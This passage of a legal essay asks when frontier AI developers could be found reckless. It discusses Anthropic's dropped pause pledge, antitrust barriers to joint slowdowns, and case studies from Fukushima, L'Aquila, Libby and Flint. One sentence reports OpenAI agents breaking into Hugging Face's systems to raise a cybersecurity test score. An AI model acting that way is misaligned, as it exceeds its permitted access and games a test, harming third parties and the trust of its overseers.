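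The argument is strongest for a disaster that can happen only once and that a rival would cause just as early. If the rival is a year behind, holding back would delay the disaster by a year, which Amodei thinks would be very valuable. The argument is much weaker for harms that add up, such as fraud, where a second model may help criminals whom the first one refused. It also does not excuse a developer whose poor security lets someone steal a dangerous model that no rival has built yet.

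Some developers go further and claim that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be the most careful. Since the court judges justification for itself, a company would need evidence that it is more careful and that its lead makes the others behave better. If its lead doesn't restrain the others, the company adds to the risk, like a sober driver who speeds past a school to stay ahead of a drunk one but can't block the road.

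There is some evidence that a leading company can influence the rest. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. But if the leader weakens its policy, the others could weaken theirs too.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment on its own if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard by itself.

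Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the evidence was more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak basis for persuading others to act. It also blamed a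 political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a model that could greatly speed up AI research, but can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their precautions. Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, where Anthropic would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this adds no commitment, since any company is free to pause.

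Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Many expect the company to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

Dropping a promise isn't reckless in itself, because a court would judge the risks Anthropic ran afterwards. Anthropic's collective-action argument is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise to stop. It is a weaker defence of any particular release, because the company would have to show that its rivals were close behind and that waiting would have made things worse.

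The new policy should at least make that argument easier to examine. Anthropic must regularly report on its models' risks and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it relies on the risks other developers would create anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the industry's total. In a recklessness case, such an admission could leave the company little to dispute except justification.

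### Could the companies have slowed down together?

If stopping alone is futile, the companies could stop together, but American antitrust law makes this difficult. Felstead explains that a unilateral pause raises little legal concern, because a claim of conspiracy requires an agreement. But a formal agreement between competitors to stop developing products could count as a restriction on output, which courts ordinarily condemn without considering the reasons for it. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

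Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but few companies would want to spend years in court testing this.

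On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for companies to coordinate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

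The plaintiffs trace the supposed agreement to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" replacing "individual accountability", but not to any company slowing down by itself. They would still have to prove that a public exchange of essays and posts amounted to an agreement.

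If a joint pause would have been illegal, a court shouldn't count it as a precaution the companies skipped. But this is only a partial excuse, because companies can lawfully ask the government for permission to coordinate, as Amodei did when he requested a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin work. That would make it harder for OpenAI to claim later that antitrust law had held it back. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so a company could fairly say it asked for help and didn't get it.

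Developers can also act alone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A short pause after an embarrassing incident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead for a year, but it shows that companies can stop without an agreement. In his essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did.

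### Is it enough to follow industry practice?

Industry practice is useful evidence of what precautions are feasible and what they cost. Under *Bolam*, English courts usually defer to standard practice among doctors, but American courts have deferred less to other industries. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court still held the owners responsible.

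Normal industry practice deserves especially little deference in frontier AI because a handful of companies make up most of the industry. If three of them shorten their safety tests, shorter tests become the normal practice, even if nobody has found a reason to think they are adequate. AI companies also have only a few years of experience, with models they keep replacing, whereas doctors can judge a treatment by a long record of patients.

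Evidence of good practice may still help a developer accused of recklessness. A company that tested more than any of its rivals is unlikely to have been indifferent, even if it didn't test enough. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which OpenAI answered that it had tested its model thoroughly and used the latest methods to test for effects on users' mental health. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If they can prove this, the quality of its methods may matter less than the fact that it had planned to spend longer using them.

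### What if no precaution would have worked?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks negligence law has a gap because courts ask whether a defendant carried out an activity carefully enough, but not whether the defendant should have carried it out at all. If a model does something dangerous that current science can't predict or prevent, a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil therefore argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

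Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model anyway can itself be careless. A company that can't make its model safe can keep it off the market.

He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a batsman hit a ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the chance of hitting anyone was too small for the club to be liable. But Lord Reid added that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all". He also refused to consider how difficult it would be to make the ground safer. His approach is stricter than comparing costs with benefits, because a club can't defend a substantial risk by showing that a higher fence would be expensive.

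In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a diet drug. A drug company's duties range from giving a warning, to strengthening it, to withdrawing the drug. The company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

Courts sometimes refuse to question whether someone should have engaged in an activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour slightly endangers pedestrians for very little benefit, but few judges would let a jury hold him liable for choosing it, because people generally accept the risks of ordinary driving. Ramakrishnan doubts that people similarly accept the release of an AI system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour that the company can't control, and he seems right. He also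 found no case in which a developer answered a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

Developers have a good reason not to defend a dangerous release by saying they couldn't reduce the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks this defense would invite punitive damages, which the Second Restatement allows for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A developer that says "we knew this might happen and could do nothing about it" admits that it knew about the risk and knew that only holding the model back would have avoided it.

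A developer who says "we had no idea this could happen" is in a much better position, because it is denying that it was aware of the risk. The two claims are easy to confuse when a company calls a model's behaviour unpredictable. If the company didn't foresee a particular failure but knew that similar models often fail in dangerous ways, it was aware of a general danger, as the chewing gum company was in *Warner-Lambert*.

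A court must still decide how large a disputed risk was. The judges in *Bolton* could count how often balls had left the ground. Lord Reid's rule applies only once a court has decided that a risk is substantial, so if the court accepts the sceptics' estimate, a developer may be justified in releasing a model even if nothing could make it safer.

Keeping a model off the market also may not be enough, because someone could steal it or its developer could lose control of it while using it internally for research. If a model is dangerous even inside the company, the equivalent of not playing cricket is not training it.

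## How have courts treated disputed forecasts of earthquakes and tsunamis?

Judges in Japan and Italy have had to decide what people should have done about earthquakes that some experts thought possible and others doubted. They had less information than the judges in *Bolton v Stone*. The defendants in both countries faced claims of negligence, so the cases are only a partial guide to recklessness, which also depends on what a defendant believed.

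### A forecast for a place with no record

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast, with the main buildings of four of its six reactors on ground about 10 metres above sea level. In February 2002, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating the tsunamis that could hit nuclear plants. The method relied on records of past earthquakes. Because these included no large tsunami-producing earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima, the method assumed that none would occur there. It gave the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a maximum wave height of 5.7 metres.

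Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment that contradicted this. Its panel of specialists counted three such earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. The panel treated 800 kilometres of the trench as a single zone and concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could strike anywhere in it. It estimated about a 20% chance of one somewhere in the zone within 30 years. For any particular 200-kilometre stretch, that meant roughly one every 530 years.

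*業務上過失致死傷被告事件* ("a case of professional negligence causing death and injury"), the Tokyo High Court's 2023 appeal judgment in the later criminal case, describes why many people doubted the assessment. The panel gave little reason for treating the trench as one zone, except that it couldn't be sure such earthquakes happened only in the north. Many seismologists thought that differences in the seabed along the trench were important. When a TEPCO engineer emailed a panel member to ask what the conclusion was based on, he learned only that members had argued both ways and the panel had decided such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2003, the Headquarters itself graded the reliability of both the zone and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

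According to a 2025 civil judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the Cabinet Office's disaster planners doubted that the little data behind the assessment justified spending large sums. They would therefore have preferred to withhold it, but they settled for a warning in the preface.

But the assessment had considerable support among seismologists. Those surveyed in 2004 gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that it would not strike off Fukushima.

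### What did TEPCO do about the 15.7-metre estimate?

Japan revised its earthquake safety guidelines for nuclear plants in 2006, and the regulator told operators to recheck their existing reactors. For this recheck, TEPCO's engineers asked a subsidiary to calculate the tsunami that would follow if an earthquake like the one in 1896 struck off Fukushima. In March 2008, the subsidiary reported that the tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, which would put the ground there under more than five metres of water.

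The engineers briefed Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, on 10 June. The number startled everyone at the meeting who hadn't seen it before. The engineers told Muto that the assessment had no clear basis, but that TEPCO would have to use it because experts involved in reviewing the safety check wanted it included. They also showed him a calculation, based partly on the seismologists' survey, that put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at one of the reactors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year.

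At a second meeting on 31 July, Muto heard that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least four years. He decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. TEPCO would keep using the old method for the safety check and build whatever defences the study called for. His staff took the plan to outside experts, who made some comments but did not object in the end. One of them said that TEPCO would need positive evidence to disregard the assessment, and suggested looking for sand that ancient tsunamis had left along the coast. TEPCO did so. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, accepted the plan in August.

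The Society was still working on the question on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The plant lost power, three reactors melted down and hydrogen explosions injured 13 people. Prosecutors later attributed the deaths of 44 patients to the evacuation.

The subsidiary's model was roughly right about the wave, but the disaster did not prove the assessment right. The earthquake released about eleven times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the model, and nobody at TEPCO had forecast it.

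### Why did the criminal courts acquit the executives?

Public prosecutors declined to bring charges. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, explains that a citizens' review panel twice voted to prosecute, which forced a trial with court-appointed lawyers as prosecutors. The lawyers charged Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, with professional negligence resulting in death and injury.

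The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. It held that how reliable a forecast must be depends on what the defendant would have had to do in response. The prosecution listed seawalls, watertight buildings and backup equipment on higher ground, but didn't show that TEPCO could have finished all this work by March 2011. The only other way to prevent the accident was to shut down the plant until the work was done.

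Shutting down a nuclear plant is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, and TEPCO would have had to give local and national authorities concrete reasons for it. The court also found that Japanese law at the time required protection against natural disasters that people could reasonably predict from the latest science, but not absolute safety. It therefore decided that the evidence for a tsunami above 10 metres was not reliable and specific enough to justify a shutdown. The presiding judge said it would be "impossible to operate a nuclear plant" if operators had to provide for every possible tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

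The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. It accepted that the assessment was too important for anyone in the industry to ignore, but held that it did not convey a "realistic possibility" of such a tsunami. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. On 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025) made the other two acquittals final. The judges unanimously found the High Court's view reasonable because the assessment lacked positive evidence and had a low reliability grade, and because regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it.

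The lower courts gave considerable weight to how others had responded to the assessment. One nearby operator left it out of its safety check. Another put some tsunami defences in place but kept its reactor running while it did so. Nobody inside or outside TEPCO told the executives to shut the plant down.

The inaction of other companies and the regulators is fair evidence of how a competent person would have read the assessment, but it is weaker than it looks. If each company waits for another to act on a forecast, they can all cite each other's inaction. The regulators' silence is also a poor guide if they were too close to the industry. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that a parliamentary commission blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators" and TEPCO. TEPCO also did not report the 15.7-metre estimate to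 the regulator for almost three years.

Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges, agreed with the acquittals but wrote separately that TEPCO had a duty to report the estimate promptly. TEPCO didn't report it until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. If the government had known in 2008, it could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and couldn't have restarted until TEPCO complied, so all the threatened reactors might have been off when the wave came. Kusano conceded that deciding whether the government would have given the order would take careful examination. The prosecution had not charged the executives with failing to report, so the courts couldn't convict them of it.

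Kusano's point seems right, and it follows from the District Court's own reasoning. If a drastic precaution requires a highly reliable forecast, one that takes little effort should require a much less reliable one. The doubts about the assessment were a respectable reason to keep the plant open, but hardly a reason not to send the regulator a report.

The prosecution argued on appeal that courts should judge the reliability of a forecast by science alone. The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda rejects this in a commentary on the Supreme Court's decision, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025). Scientists can tell a court how well the evidence supports a forecast, but not how much support it needs before the state may punish someone for ignoring it. In Maeda's view, that depends on the value of the activity, the gravity of the harm, how foreseeable it was and how much care the public expects. He also reads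 the decision as confirming that a vague sense of unease, a concept Japanese scholars developed during an earlier wave of pollution cases, isn't enough for criminal negligence.

### Was it worth building the breakwater?

The figures Muto saw allow a rough check on his decision. The tsunami came 33 months after the June briefing. If the annual chance of a tsunami above 10 metres was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the chance of one in those 33 months was between about 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 36,000.

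Suppose every such tsunami would cause 13.3 trillion yen in damage, the figure a civil court later used. Over 30 years, the expected damage is about 40 billion yen at the higher probability and 4 billion at the lower. A breakwater costing tens of billions of yen that removed the whole risk might barely have been worth building at the higher probability, but not at the lower. Also counting the deaths and the more than 160,000 people who had to leave their homes would strengthen the case for building it.

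The probabilities were also uncertain. The method was still experimental, and its estimate of the annual chance at reactor 4 rose from slightly under 1 in 100,000 in 2004 to slightly under 1 in 10,000 in an updated analysis, which TEPCO formally received after the disaster. A tenfold revision is enough to change whether the breakwater was justified, but not whether TEPCO should have told the regulator.

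### Why did two civil courts disagree?

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay 13.321 trillion yen, an amount they could never have paid. Yamaguchi (2022), in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, puts this at about $94 billion. About 7.1 trillion yen was for compensating victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for dismantling the reactors.

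Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that the court found the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading earthquake and tsunami researchers had compiled it. The court reasoned that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the nation, so operators had to guard against even a remote risk of one. It called Muto's request for a study a failure to act rather than a precaution, because he delayed every defence while he waited for the answer. It found that making the main buildings and equipment watertight would have taken about two years and could have prevented the accident. A fifth director, Akio Komori, escaped liability because his failure to act began only in about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

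The civil ruling differed from the criminal acquittals partly because criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and because the criminal courts were considering a shutdown while the civil court was considering watertight doors. But the judges also had different ideas about what makes a forecast credible. The civil court relied heavily on who had made the forecast and how, whereas the criminal courts wanted to know the reasons behind it. The criminal courts' approach is closer to *Bolitho*, where the House of Lords refused to treat experts' eminence as a substitute for logic. It is also more useful for disputed risks, because both sides usually have eminent experts.

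The Tokyo High Court reversed the civil judgment in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for requiring the company to build defences quickly. The court weighed the scale of a possible accident against the duty to supply electricity, given what people knew and expected at the time. TEPCO's two plants in Fukushima produced the equivalent of about 23% of its region's annual demand. The court also noted that of 18 earthquake forecasts the Headquarters graded, five received a C for their zone and none received a D.

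This reversal means that neither the standard of proof nor the cost of a shutdown fully explains the acquittals, because a civil court considering precautions short of a shutdown also found the forecast too weak. The result seems harsh for the shareholders, since a company can start with the cheapest defences while it waits for better evidence.

The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has ruled on their case, which is easy to confuse with other Fukushima cases it has decided. In June 2022, it held by three votes to one that the state was not liable to evacuees, as JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports. *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a note by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), lists eight rulings on evacuees' claims that the court made final in January 2026. TEPCO must compensate victims of a nuclear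 accident whether or not it was at fault, so its payments don't show that any executive was negligent.

### What did the L'Aquila experts do wrong?

Small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. A local technician alarmed residents by predicting a major earthquake, using a method that geologists rejected. After a magnitude 4.1 tremor on 30 March, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's Major Risks Commission for the next day. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports that a wiretap later indicated that he had called the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

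Six scientists and engineers attended, along with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Their main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely, though they couldn't rule one out. Giulio Selvaggi, a seismologist, says they showed a map on which L'Aquila was purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and it aired afterward. In it, he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy, as quoted in Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Most experts say this is false. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.1 tremor, so a few small tremors can do little to use up that energy.

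A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. The prosecution said that 29 of them would normally have left their homes after a smaller shock that night, but stayed inside because the authorities had reassured them.

Italian prosecutors charged the seven defendants in the L'Aquila case with assessing the earthquake risk badly and falsely reassuring the public. Many scientists abroad mistakenly thought Italy was trying seismologists for failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He called their analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he thought their guilt was worse because they had gone along uncritically with Bertolaso's media operation.

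An appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers in November 2014. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) summarises the court's 389 pages of reasons. At trial, Billi had judged the experts by their legal duties as commission members, which the appeal judges thought too vague for the purpose. They asked instead whether the experts had followed the science of the time, and found that in 2009 there was no reason to think the tremors had made a large earthquake more likely. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals in November 2015, according to INGV, the country's geophysics institute.

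De Bernardinis remained convicted, with a two-year suspended sentence. The appeal judges agreed with Billi that official reassurance had led some people to stay indoors, but they held De Bernardinis alone responsible. He had spread the idea that the tremors were a good sign, and relatives of many victims said this had persuaded the victims they were safe. The judges convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16, probably because there was stronger evidence for some victims than for others that the interview had influenced them.

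The six experts had described the risk as small, and the earthquake that followed is not evidence against them. De Bernardinis had changed "unlikely" to "no danger". His statement would have been false even if no earthquake had followed, because L'Aquila was one of the most earthquake-prone places in Italy with or without the tremors.

The appeal court's account of the science is disputed. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia told Cartlidge that a cluster of tremors does change the probability of a major earthquake. He said that 99 in 100 clusters come to nothing, but that they are still an important warning sign. A 1% chance of an earthquake within days might justify sleeping in the car for a few nights, though probably not evacuating a city. Judging experts by the science of their time is a good rule, but a court may first have to decide what that science was when scientists disagree about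 it.

### Would any of them have been reckless?

Neither Japanese nor Italian criminal law has a separate category of recklessness. Both instead use intention, which can include accepting a harm that one foresees, and negligence, which can include foreseeing a harm but trusting that it won't happen. A verdict of negligence, or an acquittal, therefore doesn't translate directly into American or English terms. In both countries, professional judges decided these cases and had to explain their verdicts at length, whereas an American or English jury could have reached any of these verdicts without saying which expert it believed.

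Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would first have to prove that Muto was aware of a risk. This looks easier than the acquittals suggest. The District Court accepted that the executives knew of information pointing to a possible tsunami above 10 metres, but found that they didn't think it was reliable. Muto had seen an annual probability and evidence that seismologists leaned slightly towards the more worrying view. Like Gordon, he could reasonably doubt the forecast, but he would have struggled to say he thought the risk was zero.

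The prosecutor would then have to prove that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and the Japanese rulings would make that very difficult. If a forecast is too weak to require a shutdown, keeping the plant running is probably justified, even for someone who is aware of the risk. On the belief-centred view, an executive who privately believed the forecast could still be reckless. Stark would probably agree, since it is hard to call a belief unreasonable when many seismologists share it.

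De Bernardinis's case would depend on whether he believed what he said. If he thought that small tremors prevent large ones, he was careless but not reckless. If he suspected that the experts had not said this and reassured people anyway, he consciously took the risk that they would stay indoors and die. The wiretap is evidence about Bertolaso's motives, which may have differed from those of De Bernardinis, his deputy.

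The idea that a weaker forecast can justify a less burdensome precaution applies equally to recklessness, where it helps a court decide whether running a risk was justified. An AI developer could cite the Japanese cases against a claim that disputed predictions obliged it to stop training models. It would have more trouble using them to defend withholding an alarming test result from a regulator that had asked for such results. L'Aquila suggests that a developer may side with the sceptics in its public statements but shouldn't overstate their certainty.

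The link between reassurance and harm would be harder to prove in an AI case than in the L'Aquila case. Residents of L'Aquila could have slept outdoors, but individuals have no similar way to escape an AI takeover. A prosecutor would have to show that the reassurance stopped governments or other companies from acting, and that their action would have prevented the harm.

The Japanese test also favours defendants when the feared disaster has never happened before. Three earthquakes in four centuries weren't enough to make a fourth, in a new place, a "realistic possibility", and a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened at all. But AI developers can test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, whereas TEPCO could not trigger an earthquake to measure the tsunami. Developers also decide whether to build the system that might cause the disaster.

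## What do environmental prosecutions show about proving awareness of danger?

A company that mines asbestos or makes chemicals creates the danger itself, and it often learns of the danger first because it has its workers' X-rays and the water samples from under its factory. TEPCO, by contrast, did not cause the tsunami, and outside seismologists knew at least as much about the danger as its executives did. Awareness should therefore be easier to prove against the mining or chemical company. In the best-known cases prosecutors had plenty of evidence of awareness, and their difficulties mostly concerned other issues.

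### What is knowing endangerment?

Three American pollution laws, on hazardous waste, water and air, contain an offence called knowing endangerment. Under the hazardous-waste law (published on GovInfo), a person commits it by knowingly handling such waste in breach of the rules while knowing that this puts someone else "in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury". A person can be convicted even if no one is harmed, and the maximum sentence is fifteen years in prison.

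Knowing endangerment requires more than recklessness does. Under the statute's definitions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the defendant must be aware or believe that his conduct is "substantially certain to cause danger". Only what he personally knew or believed counts, so a prosecutor can't convict one manager by adding together what five managers knew. But the prosecutor may use evidence that the defendant took steps to shield himself from the facts.

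The defendant must be nearly certain that he is putting someone in danger, but need not be nearly certain that anyone will be injured. The first company convicted of the offence, Protex, recycled drums that had held toxic chemicals, and its workers suffered solvent poisoning. In ELR's *United States v. Protex Indus* (1989), a federal appeal court rejected the company's argument that the offence was too vague as the trial judge had applied it. The court explained that "substantially certain" describes the defendant's state of mind, not the likelihood of injury. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head is certain that he is endangering the stranger, who will probably live.

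This distinction matters when experts disagree. Suppose Hilda, the developer who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, does so because she thinks the worried experts have a 20% chance of being right. If they are right, her model will cause a catastrophe, and if they are wrong, it is harmless. She is then far from certain that there is any danger, so she may be reckless, but she has not knowingly endangered anyone. The offence is much better suited to substances whose dangers are undisputed.

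Knowing endangerment also requires breaking some other rule. In *United States v. Borowski* (1992), workers at a metal-finishing business suffered rashes and nosebleeds while pouring chemicals into sinks that drained to the public sewer. An appeal court threw out the owner's convictions for knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act because the chemicals had hurt the workers before reaching the sewer, so the illegal discharge had not put them in danger. This requirement gives companies clear notice of what they mustn't do, but it means the offence hardly covers new hazards that nobody has regulated.

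The Clean Air Act has a lesser offence of negligent endangerment, punishable by up to one year in prison for a first conviction. Congress did not create an offence of reckless endangerment between negligent and knowing endangerment.

### Why did the W. R. Grace prosecution fail?

The chemical company W. R. Grace mined vermiculite, a mineral used in insulation, near Libby, Montana, from 1963 to 1990. The vermiculite contained asbestos. According to ABA Journal's *Jury Acquits W.R. Grace and Former Execs in Landmark Criminal Asbestos Case*, at least 200 people in the town of 2,600 have died of asbestos-related diseases.

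Researchers had established decades earlier that asbestos can kill, and prosecutors alleged that Grace and its executives knew this. According to the Department of Justice's *W.R. Grace Co. v. United States*, the indictment alleged that they distributed contaminated vermiculite for people in Libby to use, despite knowing that exposure would harm them.

Much of the fibre at Libby belonged to mineral types that the detailed asbestos regulations did not list, so Grace also argued that the word "asbestos" in the Clean Air Act gave it no fair notice that releasing those types was a crime. The trial judge, Donald Molloy, accepted a version of this argument, but an appeal court reversed him in 2007 and revived a charge of conspiring to commit knowing endangerment.

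In May 2009, a jury acquitted Grace and the three executives still on trial. According to The New York Times' *Chemical Company Is Acquitted in Asbestos Case* (2009), one problem was that the knowing endangerment offence took effect only in 1990, the year the mine closed. Molloy had also refused to let jurors see memos in which executives discussed the costs of people dying in Libby, because he thought the memos would be too prejudicial. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm acquitted in asbestos case* adds that prosecutors had withheld information that undermined a key witness, a former Grace executive. The defence said Grace had bought a dirty plant and spent years cleaning it up.

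A month later, the government moved to drop its case against the last defendant, a former company lawyer, according to WilmerHale, which defended him. American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so the verdicts are final.

The verdict is poor evidence that the executives were unaware of the danger, because the jurors gave no reasons and had not seen the memos. On Simons's view, indifference to people's deaths is a large part of what makes someone culpable. A judge may still exclude documents that show it, for fear that they will make jurors too angry to consider whether the prosecution has proved the rest of its case.

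### Did Flint officials know enough to warn people?

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease followed. People usually catch this severe pneumonia by breathing in droplets of contaminated water. By late 2015, at least 90 people had fallen ill and 12 had died.

Nick Lyon, the head of Michigan's health department, knew about the outbreak by January 2015, but the state did not announce it until January 2016. Prosecutors charged Lyon and Eden Wells, the state's chief medical executive, with involuntary manslaughter, which in Michigan can be proved by showing gross negligence. At a preliminary hearing, a professor who had studied the outbreak testified that Lyon had said people have to die of something.

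Lyon's lawyers replied that the department's experts were still investigating and did not agree on the source. The dispute was real, since many of the patients had stayed at one hospital, and researchers later argued about how many cases came from its plumbing and how many from the change in the city's water.

But the dispute had little bearing on whether to warn people. Antibiotics can cure Legionnaires' disease if doctors recognise it early, and a doctor who knows about an outbreak is more likely to test for it, whatever the outbreak's source. As with TEPCO's unreported tsunami estimate, weak evidence is enough to justify an easy precaution. Lyon's best defence was that telling the public wasn't his job, or that he reasonably left it to county officials.

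No jury ever considered any of this. In 2018, judges found enough evidence to send Lyon and Wells to trial, which requires much less than proof of guilt. New prosecutors dropped the charges in 2019 and began again. In January 2021, a judge who had heard their evidence in secret as a one-person grand jury indicted Lyon and Wells on nine counts of manslaughter each. The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously held in June 2022 that state law lets such a judge investigate but not indict. Lower courts then dismissed the charges, and the state's last appeals failed in 2023.

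The collapse therefore says nothing about what the two officials knew. Nor did the 2018 rulings establish that they were guilty.

### What was Schmidheiny thinking?

Italian courts have disagreed since 2012 about the state of mind of Stephan Schmidheiny, a Swiss industrialist. From the mid-1970s until 1986 he controlled the Italian factories of Eternit, which made asbestos-cement roofs and pipes. The largest was in Casale Monferrato in north-western Italy, where dust from the plant killed many people who had never worked in it.

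The first prosecutors deliberately avoided charging him with homicide. Zirulia (2013), in *Processo Eternit*, explains that they chose two intentional offences against public safety, leaving out safety measures and causing a disaster. Since these offences concern danger to the public, the prosecutors hoped to rely on epidemiology, which compares rates of disease between groups, rather than trace the cause of each illness among the 2,847 victims they listed.

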